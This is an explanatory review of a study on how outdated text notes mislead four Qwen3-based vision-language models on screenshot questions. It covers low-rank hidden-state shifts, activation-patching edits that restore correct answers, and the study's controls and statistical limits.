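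Gong and colleagues tested InternVL3.5, MiniCPM-V 4.5, Qwen3-VL and Holo2, a model specialised in operating computers. Depending on the model, stale sentences overturned 4.1 to 33.5% of previously correct answers, compared with 1.5 to 3.7% for irrelevant sentences. In the least affected model, the difference was therefore at most 2.6 percentage points. When stale sentences overturned an answer, the model switched to the named location in 69 to 99% of cases, whereas errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would have gone there a third of the time.

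In a further experiment, they varied how certain the sentence sounded. For each model, they used only items that it had answered correctly without a sentence but had answered with the outdated location after at least one stale sentence. This left 417 items for InternVL3.5, 263 for MiniCPM-V 4.5, 159 for Qwen3-VL and 165 for Holo2. The table shows how often each model chose the outdated location.

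| What the sentence conveys | InternVL3.5 (%) | MiniCPM-V 4.5 (%) | Qwen3-VL (%) | Holo2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guess with low confidence | 30.7 | 29.3 | 23.3 | 30.9 |
| A tentative reading | 37.2 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| A weak suggestion | 36.2 | 42.2 | 31.4 | 33.3 |
| A plain record | 32.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| An indication | 38.8 | 52.5 | 45.3 | 40.0 |
| A clear observation | 47.7 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 61.8 |
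| An established fact | 50.1 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 80.0 |

The most certain wording misled every model most often, but the effect did not increase steadily as the wording became more certain. A plain record misled InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM-V 4.5 less often than a tentative reading did. These rates are much higher than they would be for all questions, because the sample includes only items that had already proved vulnerable.

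The prompt format alone also changed some of the selected answers. When Gong and colleagues asked the questions in this experiment's common prompt format without a stale sentence, the models no longer answered 5 to 13% of the selected items correctly. These items were counted in the denominator but never as misled, so the percentages in the table slightly understate the effect on the remaining items. For example, the most certain sentence misled Holo2 on 132 (89%) of the 148 items it still answered correctly without that sentence.

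### From displacements to directions

To find the Prior Directions, Gong and colleagues used the most certain wording and read the hidden state at the last token of the input, from which the model produces its answer letter. For each item i, the displacement is

Δzᵢ = hᵢ(stale sentence) − hᵢ(irrelevant sentence).

Both states come from prompts with the same screenshot, instruction and candidates. The subtracted state comes from a prompt with an irrelevant sentence rather than no added sentence, so the subtraction cancels some of the effect that any added sentence would have.

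The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Take 500 items per model and divide them into five groups of 100.
2. Set one group aside, compute the displacements of the other 400 items, and subtract their average.
3. Apply an SVD and keep the first k directions as the columns of a matrix B. The projector onto them is P = BBᵀ.
4. Measure how much of the 100 remaining displacements lies in this subspace.
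5. Repeat until every group has served once as the test group.

Gong and colleagues did this separately for each model and for each layer from 24 to 36, the last third of the network. In these layers the state at the last position is close to the output, so it probably reflects the answer letter strongly.

They chose the 500 items without regard to whether the stale sentence changed the answer. Even the most affected model kept about two thirds of its correct answers when the sentence was added. The Prior Directions therefore describe how stale text shifts the model's state in general, including the many cases where it doesn't mislead the model.

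### Held-out capture

Held-out capture is the average share of a new displacement's squared length that lies in the fitted subspace:

C = average of ‖PΔz‖² / ‖Δz‖² over the test items.

Gong and colleagues then average the score over the 13 layers. A value of 1 would mean that the subspace fully contains every new displacement. They fit the subspace to centred displacements but test it on uncentred ones, so a shift common to all items lowers the score unless that shift lies in the subspace.

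This measure avoids the circularity of the check in Nullu because it involves no edit and uses test items that were left out of the fit.

Capture weights every item equally, however short its displacement. Suppose one displacement has a squared length of 100 and the subspace contains 90% of it, while another has a squared length of 1 and the subspace contains 10%. The capture is then 50%, even though the subspace contains 89% of their combined squared length. The published values could therefore understate how well the subspace describes the large displacements, or overstate it if the subspace contains a smaller share of the large displacements than of the small ones.

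Each cell of the next table gives the capture of the Prior Directions, then that of permuted pairing, a control that fits the subspace after shuffling which stale state is paired with which irrelevant-sentence state. The last row gives k/4,096, the expected capture of a random subspace of the same rank.

| Model | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.107 / 0.046 | 0.189 / 0.093 | 0.277 / 0.164 | 0.371 / 0.270 | 0.497 / 0.383 |
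| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.185 / 0.177 | 0.342 / 0.315 | 0.439 / 0.388 | 0.503 / 0.442 | 0.568 / 0.504 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.200 / 0.191 | 0.358 / 0.333 | 0.465 / 0.401 | 0.551 / 0.447 | 0.624 / 0.506 |
| Holo2 | 0.199 / 0.171 | 0.327 / 0.284 | 0.437 / 0.358 | 0.540 / 0.415 | 0.640 / 0.511 |
| Random subspace | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |

The subspace has 32 directions, less than 1% of the 4,096 available, but captures between half and two thirds of a new displacement, 64 to 82 times as much as a random subspace of that size. Stale sentences clearly push the state in related directions across screenshots.

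How compact the shifts are depends on the model. In Qwen3-VL, each of the first four directions adds about 0.09 to the capture on average, each of the next four about 0.03, and each of the last sixteen less than 0.005. In InternVL3.5, the gains start lower and fall more slowly, and 32 directions capture only half of the squared length. In every model, additional directions keep helping up to the highest rank in the table. Even the last sixteen directions in Qwen3-VL each capture about 19 times as much as a random direction would, so 32 is a convenient cut-off and not a measure of how many directions the effect spans.

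### What shuffling the pairs changes

The random subspace is an easy baseline to beat. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so almost any subspace fitted to differences between real states would do better. Permuted pairing is a stricter control because it uses the same states.

Let the rows of A be the states with stale sentences and the rows of H the states with irrelevant sentences, in the same order of items and with each condition's average subtracted. The SVD of the displacements A − H depends only on the matrix

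(A − H)ᵀ(A − H) = AᵀA + HᵀH − AᵀH − HᵀA.

Up to a constant factor, AᵀA and HᵀH are the covariances within the two conditions. Each describes how the states vary from item to item under one type of sentence. The other two terms contain the cross-covariance, which describes how an item's stale state varies with its irrelevant-sentence state.

Shuffling the rows of A means multiplying it by a permutation matrix Π. Because ΠᵀΠ = I, the matrix becomes

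(ΠA − H)ᵀ(ΠA − H) = AᵀA + HᵀH − AᵀΠᵀH − HᵀΠA.

Shuffling leaves each condition's covariance unchanged and, on average, removes the cross-covariance. A random permutation is equally likely to pair a row of H with any row of A, and the mean of A is zero after centring, so the cross terms average to zero over all permutations. Only AᵀA + HᵀH remains, although any single permutation can leave chance remainders. Shuffling also leaves the average displacement unchanged, so this control can't test a plain mean-difference vector.

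Pairing each item's stale state with its own irrelevant state cancels the screenshot's effect. Suppose a state has two entries, the first dependent on the screenshot and the second on the sentence. Two items have the states (5, 0) and (−5, 0) with irrelevant sentences, and (5, 1) and (−5, −1) with stale ones. The correct pairing gives the displacements (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the SVD returns (0, 1). If we swap the pairs, the differences are (10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the SVD returns a direction that is almost entirely about the screenshot and captures only about 1% of the squared length of the true displacements.

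Unlike in this example, the permuted subspace in the four models reaches 77 to 89% of the capture that correct pairing achieves at rank 32. Most of the shift caused by stale text is therefore along directions in which the states already differ from item to item. Correct pairing raises capture by 0.064 to 0.129 at this rank. At rank 2, it raises capture by 0.061 in InternVL3.5, 0.028 in Holo2, and less than 0.01 in the other two models.

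Correct pairing must do better than permuted pairing on the data used for fitting, because an SVD finds the subspace that captures the most of the centred displacements it receives. Testing on new items shows that the advantage isn't merely overfitting. Some advantage was to be expected there too, because both states of an item come from the same screenshot and question, and subtracting them removes shared content that the permuted fit has to use some of its directions to capture. The control therefore shows that pairing helps to identify the shift, but pairing would probably also help with many other changes to the prompt, whether or not they involve outdated information.

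### Twenty permutations on three models

Because a single shuffle might give an unusually bad subspace, Gong and colleagues repeated the permuted fit with 20 different shuffles for InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL and Holo2, at all five ranks. For MiniCPM-V 4.5 they have only the original shuffle.

The correct pairing captured more than any of the 300 permuted fits. At rank 32, the average permuted capture was 0.384 in InternVL3.5, 0.507 in Qwen3-VL and 0.511 in Holo2, nearly the same as in the original runs. The standard deviation across shuffles ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0026 over all models and ranks. The correct pairing's smallest advantage was 0.008, for Qwen3-VL at rank 2, which was about eight times the standard deviation for that model and rank.

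These standard deviations measure only the variation between shuffles, since the 500 items and their division into groups stayed fixed. The 15 combinations of model and rank are also far from 15 independent confirmations, because they share the same items and each larger subspace contains the smaller ones. The advantages of more than 0.1 at rank 32 seem likely to hold with other screenshots, but differences of 0.008 might shrink or vanish. Repeatedly resampling the items, rather than reshuffling, would measure this uncertainty.

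### Why the shifts might share so few directions

The answer format may explain part of the low rank. Suppose the state at the last token contains one of four vectors, depending on which letter the model is about to write. The differences between these vectors span at most three dimensions. If a stale sentence moves the state from the correct region's letter towards the outdated region's letter, even without changing the final answer, much of the displacement will lie in these three dimensions.

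The capture values fit this account in three of the models, MiniCPM-V 4.5, Qwen3-VL and Holo2, where the gain per direction drops by a factor of about two to three after the fourth direction. The account would also explain why shuffling makes so little difference at ranks 2 and 4 in two of them, since pairing a stale state with the wrong item still gives a difference between two letters. The directions could then be those the model uses to choose among A, B, C and D in any quiz. One could test this by fitting the letter directions on prompts without a stale sentence, removing them from the displacements, and measuring how much capture the Prior Directions add.

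The sentences also vary in a limited way. The most certain wording has three templates, and a simple rule picks one based on the item's identifier. If each template shifted the state by its own fixed amount, the differences between templates would add at most two dimensions. The choice of irrelevant sentence could add a few more.

It is also unclear how much of the shift is due to the information being outdated. The irrelevant sentences name neither the correct nor the outdated region, so a displacement combines the effect of naming a location with the effect of naming a wrong one. The wording experiment has nine conditions for each item (seven levels of certainty and two controls), none of which names the correct location. If a sentence naming the correct location shifted the states within the same subspace, the Prior Directions would be better described as the directions along which text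 about a location influences the answer.

Another useful comparison would be between the model's states for two irrelevant sentences. If the Prior Directions are specific to text that favours an answer, the difference between these states should lie mostly outside them. Gong and colleagues' controls use random or permuted subspaces and, when they edit the model, vary the direction of the change, but they don't fit the directions with another kind of text in place of the stale text.

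### What "recurrent" means

Gong and colleagues call the displacements recurrent, by which they mean that a subspace fitted on some test items also captures much of the displacement for other items in the same model. The other items have different questions and candidate regions, but they share the same prompt format, sentence templates, image type and four answer letters.

This does not establish that the subspace transfers to other kinds of images or tasks, and Gong and colleagues leave transfer to other tasks open. The directions that Sonthalia and colleagues fitted, for example, often failed on a different type of picture. A comparable test here would be to fit the subspace on screenshots and apply it to photographs with outdated captions, or to have the model name the location in words instead of picking a letter.

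They also place the stale sentence in a single prompt with a single image. An agent that works on a computer for an hour writes notes in its own words and reads them alongside many earlier screens. It is unknown whether such notes shift its states along the same directions.

Recurrence within a model also doesn't imply recurrence across models. Each model has its own subspace in every layer, and the four capture values are evidence only that shifts within the same model resemble one another. The directions in InternVL3.5 and Holo2 could be entirely different.

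### Four models built on one language model

Gong and colleagues say their evidence covers four model families. The names and developers differ, but according to the models' documentation, all four derive from Qwen3, a series of text-only models from the Qwen team. All four have states with 4,096 entries, which matches the versions with about 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Language model at the start | Vision encoder at the start |
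|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | InternViT-300M |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | SigLIP2-400M |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | SigLIP2-SO-400M |
| Holo2-8B | Qwen3-8B, through Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Same as Qwen3-VL-8B |

The entry for InternVL3.5 comes from *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), and the entry for MiniCPM-V 4.5 comes from OpenBMB's model card, *MiniCPM V 4 5*. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* names the vision encoder and states that all Qwen3-VL models use Qwen3 language models. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) identifies the language model in the 8B version as Qwen3-8B. According to a copy of the *Holo2* model card, H Company fine-tuned Holo2-8B from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the variant that reasons at length before answering.

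The four models therefore represent only one language model and two families of vision encoder. Their weights differ because their developers continued training after joining the language model to the vision encoder. The Qwen team trained all parameters of Qwen3-VL on about 2.1 trillion tokens of text and images before the final stages of training. Wang and colleagues trained all parameters of InternVL3.5 on about 250 billion tokens, then used about 130 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and finally applied reinforcement learning.

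Holo2 and Qwen3-VL are the most closely related models in the set. H Company trained Holo2 on interface data, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. The company reports that Holo2-8B locates 58.9% of the elements in ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 38.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. In the experiment on wording, Holo2 was still vulnerable to stale notes on 165 items, compared with 159 for Qwen3-VL. The Prior Directions of the two models capture similar shares of their displacements at rank 32, 0.640 for Holo2 and 0.624 for Qwen3-VL. This similarity is unsurprising because the models share so much training, and it adds little independent evidence.

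The results suggest that low-rank shifts survive very different amounts and kinds of further training. We can't tell from them whether a Llama or Gemma language model, or a Qwen3 model of another size, would show the same shifts. The shared language model matters especially here because the effect comes from text. Rudman and colleagues' results suggested that models copy false numbers from prompts because of their language model, and the same could be true of stale locations. InternVL3.5 has the lowest capture at every rank. It is the only one of the four with a different type of vision encoder, but its later training also differed, so the encoder may not be the cause.

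The common origin also makes it easier to interpret tests of one model's directions in another than if the models had been trained separately. These four models started from the same coordinates and may have kept them to some extent, as Qwen2.5-VL apparently did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could project the displacements of MiniCPM-V 4.5 onto the Prior Directions of Qwen3-VL and compare the capture with the 0.0078 expected by chance. A high value would suggest that the models inherited the directions from Qwen3-8B, while a low one could mean that they developed different directions or only different coordinates.

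Gong and colleagues' study dates from July 2026, and no independent replication appears to have followed by early October. In the closest work, Lietzow and colleagues report the same division into routing and writing heads across model families and scales. But they studied conflicts between an image and remembered colours, and traced attention heads instead of fitting a subspace, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the Prior Directions. The most informative replication would use a vision-language model built on an unrelated language model, keep the permuted pairing as a control, and drop the four answer letters.

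## Does removing the Prior Directions restore the visual answer?

The Prior Directions capture about half or more of the shift that a stale note causes, but this doesn't show that they account for the wrong answer. To test this, Gong and colleagues partly reversed the shift along these directions while the model ran and checked whether its answer matched the screenshot again.

### A step towards a run that answered correctly

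For each model and each layer from 24 to 36, they fitted a subspace of rank 16 on 400 of the 500 items and kept the other 100 for testing. The edit changes the hidden state at the last token of the stale prompt and leaves all other positions alone:

z_new = z_stale − 0.25 P(z_stale − z_ref).

Here P projects onto the Prior Directions, and z_ref is the reference state, which comes from the same item's prompt with the irrelevant sentence. Multiplying both sides by P shows what happens inside the subspace. Because PP = P,

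Pz_new = Pz_stale − 0.25 Pz_stale + 0.25 Pz_ref = 0.75 Pz_stale + 0.25 Pz_ref.

The edit changes the state only along the subspace's 16 directions, where it mixes 75% of the stale state with 25% of the reference state. A factor of 1 instead of 0.25 would replace the whole component in the subspace, as *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* does with its own subspaces. The edit is thus partial activation patching, with the stale run as the base and the reference run as the source.

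Gong and colleagues call the edit "removal", but it works differently from removing Pz. Suppose the subspace has two directions that raise the scores of the answers A and B, and A is correct. The stale state has components (3, 5) and the model answers B, while the reference state has components (8, 1). The edit gives

0.75 × (3, 5) + 0.25 × (8, 1) = (4.25, 4),

so the model now answers A. Removing Pz would give (0, 0), which favours neither answer. The edit can bring back the correct answer because it takes part of that answer from the other run.

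Methods that remove Pz, such as Nullu, don't need such a run. Zhao and colleagues do add back a neutral component after their projection, but it is the same for every input. In the stale-note experiment, the added component comes from the item itself, so it changes with the screenshot and question.

The choice of test cases also ensures that the reference run gives the correct answer. Gong and colleagues count only "clean failures", which are items that the model answered correctly after the irrelevant sentence but answered with the outdated location after the stale one. There are 66 among the 400 test items of the four models. Copying the whole reference state after the last layer would give the correct letter in all 66 cases, because the scores for the next token depend only on that state. The experiment is needed to find out whether a small step along 16 directions is enough.

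The step is small in any single layer. At rank 16, the Prior Directions capture between 37% and 55% of a displacement's squared length on average. Reversing a quarter of that component leaves the edited state roughly 87 to 92% as far from the reference state as before.

### Sixty of 66 failures

The table shows the outcomes for the Prior Directions and for a subspace fitted with permuted pairing. Each cell gives the number of correct, outdated and other wrong answers, in that order.

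| Model | Clean failures | Prior Directions | Permuted pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 11 | 7 / 0 / 4 | 6 / 1 / 4 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 23 | 21 / 0 / 2 | 21 / 0 / 2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 13 | 13 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 0 |
| Holo2 | 19 | 19 / 0 / 0 | 19 / 0 / 0 |
| All | 66 | 60 / 0 / 6 | 59 / 1 / 6 |

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), a study of how vision-language models use spatial information, gives two trivial reasons an edit might seem to work. Any large enough change might bias the answer, or the model might be sensitive to any change at the edited token. Gong and colleagues controlled for both with random edits of the same length at the same position. These restored only 7 of the 66 answers and left the other 59 outdated, so the direction of the edit matters.

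With the Prior Directions, no model kept the outdated location, but six errors remained. InternVL3.5 chose a third region in 4 of 11 cases. An edit that only lowered the score of the outdated letter could produce a similar result. The model would then pick its second choice, which may often be the correct region, since it had chosen that region with the irrelevant sentence.

One could test this with a baseline that involves no edit, by taking the scores from the stale run, excluding the outdated letter, and counting how often the correct letter ranks highest among the other three. If it did in about 60 of the 66 cases, the restored answers would be weak evidence that the edit restores any information about the image.

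### Different subspaces, similar edits

The Prior Directions and the permuted subspace restored nearly the same number of answers although they are far from identical. Gong and colleagues measure how similar the two subspaces are by taking each direction of the permuted subspace, computing the share of its squared length that lies within the Prior Directions, and averaging over all 16. With Q as the projector onto the permuted subspace, this overlap is

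(1/16) · trace(PQ).

The overlap between the permuted subspace and the Prior Directions ranged from 0.400 to 0.508 across the models. This is high compared with chance, since two random subspaces of this rank would have an expected overlap of 0.004. However, about half of the permuted subspace still lies outside the Prior Directions.

However, an edit doesn't use all 16 directions equally. The permuted edit subtracts a quarter of QΔz, where Δz = z_stale − z_ref is the item's displacement. The share of this edit that lies within the Prior Directions is

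‖PQΔz‖² / ‖QΔz‖²,

and it ranged from 0.656 to 0.851.

A small example shows how the two measures can differ. Let the Prior Directions be the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional space, and the permuted subspace the first and third. They share one of two directions, so the overlap is 0.5. For the displacement (4, 1, 1), the Prior Directions give an edit along (4, 1, 0), and the permuted subspace gives an edit along (4, 0, 1). But 94% (16/17) of the second edit's squared length lies within the Prior Directions, because the displacement is largest along the shared coordinate.

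The alignment should be somewhat higher than the overlap, because projecting the true displacement onto the permuted subspace favours the directions that the two subspaces share, even if those directions have no special role in the model. Suppose one direction of the permuted subspace lies 90% within the Prior Directions and another only 10%, which again gives an overlap of 0.5. If a displacement lies within the Prior Directions and extends equally far along the two corresponding directions, its projection onto the permuted subspace has squared lengths in the ratio 9 to 1. The alignment is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

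### The aligned and orthogonal parts

To find out which part of the permuted edit restores the answers, Gong and colleagues split QΔz into a part within the Prior Directions, PQΔz, and a part at right angles to them, (I − P)QΔz. They rescaled both parts to the length of PΔz, the vector used in the original edit, and applied each separately at the same strength.

| Model | Clean failures | Restored by aligned part | Restored by orthogonal part | Still outdated after orthogonal part |
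|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 23 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL | 13 | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| Holo2 | 19 | 19 | 8 | 11 |
| All | 66 | 59 | 20 | 44 |

The aligned part raised the correct letter's score relative to the outdated letter's by 6.93 on average, while the orthogonal part raised it by 0.97. This margin has no upper limit, unlike the number of restored answers, so it shows more clearly how much stronger the aligned part is.

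The orthogonal part makes up only 15 to 34% of the permuted edit's squared length. Based on the averages, rescaling it to match the other edit made it roughly two to three times as long. It therefore probably contributes less to the actual permuted edit than the 20 answers it restored after rescaling suggest.

Still, the orthogonal part did better than the random edits, which restored 7, so directions outside the 16 Prior Directions can also affect the answer. The subspace might have missed some useful directions. Capture keeps increasing up to rank 32 in all four models, so rank 16 leaves out part of the shift that recurs across items.

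Another possible explanation is that the aligned part of the edit works better because it points more directly at a reference state that gives the correct answer, not because of anything specific to the Prior Directions. If a displacement lay entirely within the Prior Directions, the orthogonal part of the edit would be at right angles to it and would bring the state no closer to the reference state. Real displacements lie only partly within the subspace, so the orthogonal part may bring the state somewhat closer, but we don't know how much.

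One could separate these explanations by reporting the cosine between each edit and the full displacement, then comparing edits that make equal progress towards the reference state. It would also help to test (I − P)Δz, the part of the displacement outside the Prior Directions. Outside the Prior Directions, the existing experiment tests only the directions that the permuted edit happens to contain.

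### How large the edit is after 13 layers

A strength of 0.25 suggests a quarter of a patch, but the total depends on how the edits in 13 layers combine. After the edit in layer 24, the state that reaches layer 25 is no longer the one from the unedited stale run. The formula and its description fit at least three different procedures:

- The program calculates z_new from the two unedited runs and writes it over the current state. Each edit then discards the effect of the earlier ones at this position, and only the last one influences the answer letter.
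- The program calculates 0.25PΔz from the two unedited runs and subtracts it from whatever state arrives. The steps then add up from layer to layer.
- The program recalculates the difference between the arriving state and the reference state before each edit. Each step then gets smaller as the state approaches the reference.

The next table shows how much these choices could matter, assuming that the displacement and subspace are the same in every layer and that each layer passes the change on unaltered.

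| Procedure | Shift left in the subspace after 13 layers |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the state | 75% |
| Subtract the precomputed vector | −225% |
| Recalculate before each edit | 2% |

The negative value means the edit has moved the state far past the reference. If the displacement instead grew in equal steps from a thirteenth of its final size in layer 24 to its full size in layer 36, subtracting precomputed vectors would still leave −75%. The true values will differ because real layers transform the change and each has its own subspace, but they could range from a small step to more than a complete patch.

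Other work on steering language models also considers how to combine edits across layers. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors in several successive layers so that their effects build up and later layers can't undo the change. *TopoSteer* (2026) compares editing all chosen layers at once with editing them one after another. The second approach reruns the model after each edit to recalculate the next vector, because values from the unedited model may no longer fit the edited one.

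The scores suggest that the edits accumulate. A margin gain of 6.93 multiplies the odds of the correct letter against the outdated one by about 1,000. If only a quarter step in the last layer had an effect and the scores responded in proportion, a full step would change the margin by almost 28 and the odds by a factor of about a trillion. Such a large effect from one sentence seems unlikely. This estimate is approximate because the model rescales its state before computing the scores.

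Editing one layer at a time would show how much each contributes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found an extreme case in two text-only models. They copied the last token's state from a prompt with correct examples into one with shuffled examples. Copying it in one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying it in that layer and all later ones. But they started in layers 7 and 8, and a single edit near the output may have more influence.

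The restoration score that Lietzow and colleagues used would also help here, because values well above 1 would indicate that the edits overshoot.

### Does a better fit make a better edit?

Gong and colleagues conclude that the subspace that best describes the recurring shift is not necessarily the most effective one for changing behaviour. They measure how well a subspace describes the shift (geometric identification) by held-out capture, and how well it changes behaviour (behavioural efficacy) by restored answers.

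The distinction is correct in principle. For a small edit, the change in the margin between two answers is about

−0.25 g·PΔz,

where g is the gradient of the margin, a vector that gives the margin's sensitivity to each entry of the state. Capture depends on the length of PΔz, whereas the effect on behaviour depends on how far PΔz extends along g. Suppose a displacement has a component of 3 along a direction that affects the answer and 4 along one that doesn't. A subspace containing only the first direction captures 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length, and one containing only the second captures 64%. The first subspace has the full effect on the answer, while the second has none.

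But the experiment is a weak test of whether the two properties separate in these models. Permuted pairing shuffles the items only when fitting the subspace. During the edit, both methods start from the item's true displacement, which already points from the reference state to the stale one. The permuted edit therefore still uses the correct vector, projected onto a different subspace.

The two subspaces also don't differ much in capture. At rank 16, the permuted subspace captures 73% as much as the Prior Directions in InternVL3.5, 77% in Holo2, 81% in Qwen3-VL and 88% in MiniCPM-V 4.5. Since capture measures squared length, the permuted edits are on average only about 6 to 15% shorter. We wouldn't expect a difference this small to change many answers.

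The results are also close to the maximum. Both edits restored the answer in all 32 failures in Qwen3-VL and Holo2, so neither could outperform the other on these models. Results at a single strength can't reveal whether one edit would still work at a lower strength where the other would fail. Suppose a failure needs a margin gain of 3, and one edit provides 7 while the other provides 5. Both restore the answer. At half the strength, they would provide about 3.5 and 2.5, and only the first would succeed.

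The overall difference of 60 to 59 comes from one item in InternVL3.5, so the experiment can't rule out a true difference of several percentage points in either direction. Gong and colleagues used 20 shuffles to measure capture in three models, but the restored answers come from one shuffle and one split of the data. The 66 failures show that the Prior Directions aren't the only subspace that works, though the better fit may still have an advantage.

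A sweep over several strengths would be more informative. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested seven values from 0 to 3 when steering vision-language models. For stale notes, the comparison should use edits of equal length and strengths low enough to restore only about half of the answers. Lower ranks would also help. At rank 2, the permuted subspace has only 43% of the Prior Directions' capture in InternVL3.5, but 95% in Qwen3-VL. If capture matters for behaviour, the effects of the two edits should differ much more in InternVL3.5 than in Qwen3-VL. Testing this would need more than the present 11 failures.

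Gong and colleagues don't report what happens when they subtract a quarter of the full displacement, without any projection. If this restored more answers than the rank-16 edit, the rest of the displacement would matter too; if not, the 16 directions would contain most of what matters for the answer. The rank-16 edit already restores 60 of 66 answers, which leaves little room to see a difference, so the comparison would also need a lower strength.

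They also give no result for subtracting the average displacement, although centring removes exactly this average from the fit. Like other mean-difference vectors, the average would be the same for every item and would require no reference run on new inputs. Subtracting it might do little if the outdated and correct letters vary, since shifts from A to B and from B to A would largely cancel. Comparing it with the item's own displacement would show how much of the edit's success depends on information about that item.

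### Restoring a location or choosing a letter

The edit might restore the model's information about where the target is in the screenshot, or it might only raise the score of the correct letter. The reference state contains information that leads to the correct letter, so both explanations predict the same 60 restored answers.

The position and layers of the edit make the second explanation plausible. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studied language models that, after a fact has been edited, still give the old one when certain text precedes the question. When the researchers copied hidden states between runs with and without that text, the last token's state mattered mainly in the later layers. Changing this token in the last third of the network may therefore alter an answer that is already largely determined.

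Shih and colleagues show how one could tell whether an edit changes a model's internal state or only its answer. They trained a text-only model to track the state of a system through a series of moves. The state included one bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the model's hidden state, using a rank-16 subspace, and left the written text unchanged. If the edit changes the state, the model should apply the next move to the new value of the bit.

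Removing the Prior Directions restored the visual answer for 80% of the items with one set of moves and 91% with another. Edits of the same rank in random directions or outside the fitted subspace restored it for only about 2%. When Shih and colleagues kept the edited bit and changed the next move, the result changed as the rules required. An edit that simply favoured one answer could not have produced this change. One or two of the 16 directions were enough for the full effect.

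In the same task, they also steered with a vector built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. It produced the intended next state for 64% of new items with the first set of moves, but only 6 to 13% of its squared length lay within the fitted subspace. Quite different changes to the hidden state can therefore be similarly successful at changing an answer.

A comparable test for stale notes would reassign the option letters. One could take the displacement from prompts where the correct region is option A, then apply the edit to a prompt where the same region is option C. If the edit restores a location, the model should answer C, but if it only favours a letter, the model should answer A. A mixed result would also be informative, because the balance of these two effects might change between layer 24 and layer 36.

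Another control for the stale-note experiment could add the output vector of the correct letter and subtract that of the outdated one. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses a similar control when steering image tokens. It compares the results with those of three other vectors of equal length: a random direction, the output vector of the target word, and the difference between the average states of two classes of images. If adding and subtracting the letter vectors worked as well as removing the Prior Directions, with a change of equal length, the restored answers would give no reason to think that the Prior Directions carry visual information.

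Such a result could also explain why the two subspaces are about equally effective. If both contain most of the few dimensions that separate the four answer letters, the additional changes captured by the one that captures more may have little effect on the answer. A simple first check would be to measure how much of the differences between the letters' output vectors lies in each subspace.

### Diagnosis rather than repair

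In its present form, the edit can't repair a deployed model, because it requires the state from a reference run with the same screenshot and question but without the stale information. To create that run, someone must already know which sentence is out of date. They could then use the reference run's answer, which is correct in all 66 test cases, instead of applying the edit.

Gong and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool for this reason. Their results show that a limited change to the last token's state can reverse the effect of a stale sentence, even though the image, the question and the sentence all remain in the prompt. The model can still reach the correct answer with help from another run's state, but these results don't show whether it could do so without that help.

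A practical method would have to estimate the displacement from the stale run alone. It could, for instance, move the component in the subspace towards the average reference state from earlier items:

z_new = z_stale − λP(z_stale − m_ref),

where m_ref is that average and λ the strength. This resembles the mean-centred removal used in concept erasure. But the average doesn't contain the correct location for the new screenshot. If the Prior Directions also encode the model's choice of answer, moving towards the average would weaken correct and outdated answers alike.

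The method would also have to recognise when a note is wrong. Agents keep notes because they are usually helpful, so weakening their influence could hurt an agent's performance whenever the notes are accurate. In *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues raise this problem for hallucination, arguing that suppressing the language prior with a linear edit can lower performance even when the prior agrees with the image. Their method learns a language-prior subspace from states without visual input and adapts the projection to the model's uncertainty, so it doesn't need a second run known to be correct.

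A test of a repair should therefore include clean failures, accurate notes, stale notes that the model already ignores, and questions that it gets wrong even without a note. The main result should be accuracy across all of these cases, because an edit that corrects many failures caused by stale notes might also make the model ignore notes it should follow.
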